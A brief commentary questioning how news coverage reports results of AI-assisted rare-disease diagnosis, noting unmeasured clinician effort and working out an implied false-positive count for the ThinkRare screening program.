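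ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) describes the team as running 18 patients' data through the model, which makes it sound as if every case yielded an answer. It also reports that sifting the information took six to ten minutes per case. The researchers didn't measure how long the experts spent, which could be longer if most leads don't produce a diagnosis.

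The Boston team plans to measure false positives and clinician effort next. Spichak reports something close to a false-positive figure for ThinkRare, a program at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario that uses expert-written criteria to flag children for genetic testing. It has led to 21 diagnoses, with a success rate of 70%. If that is the share of tested children who received a diagnosis, about nine others were tested but did not receive one.
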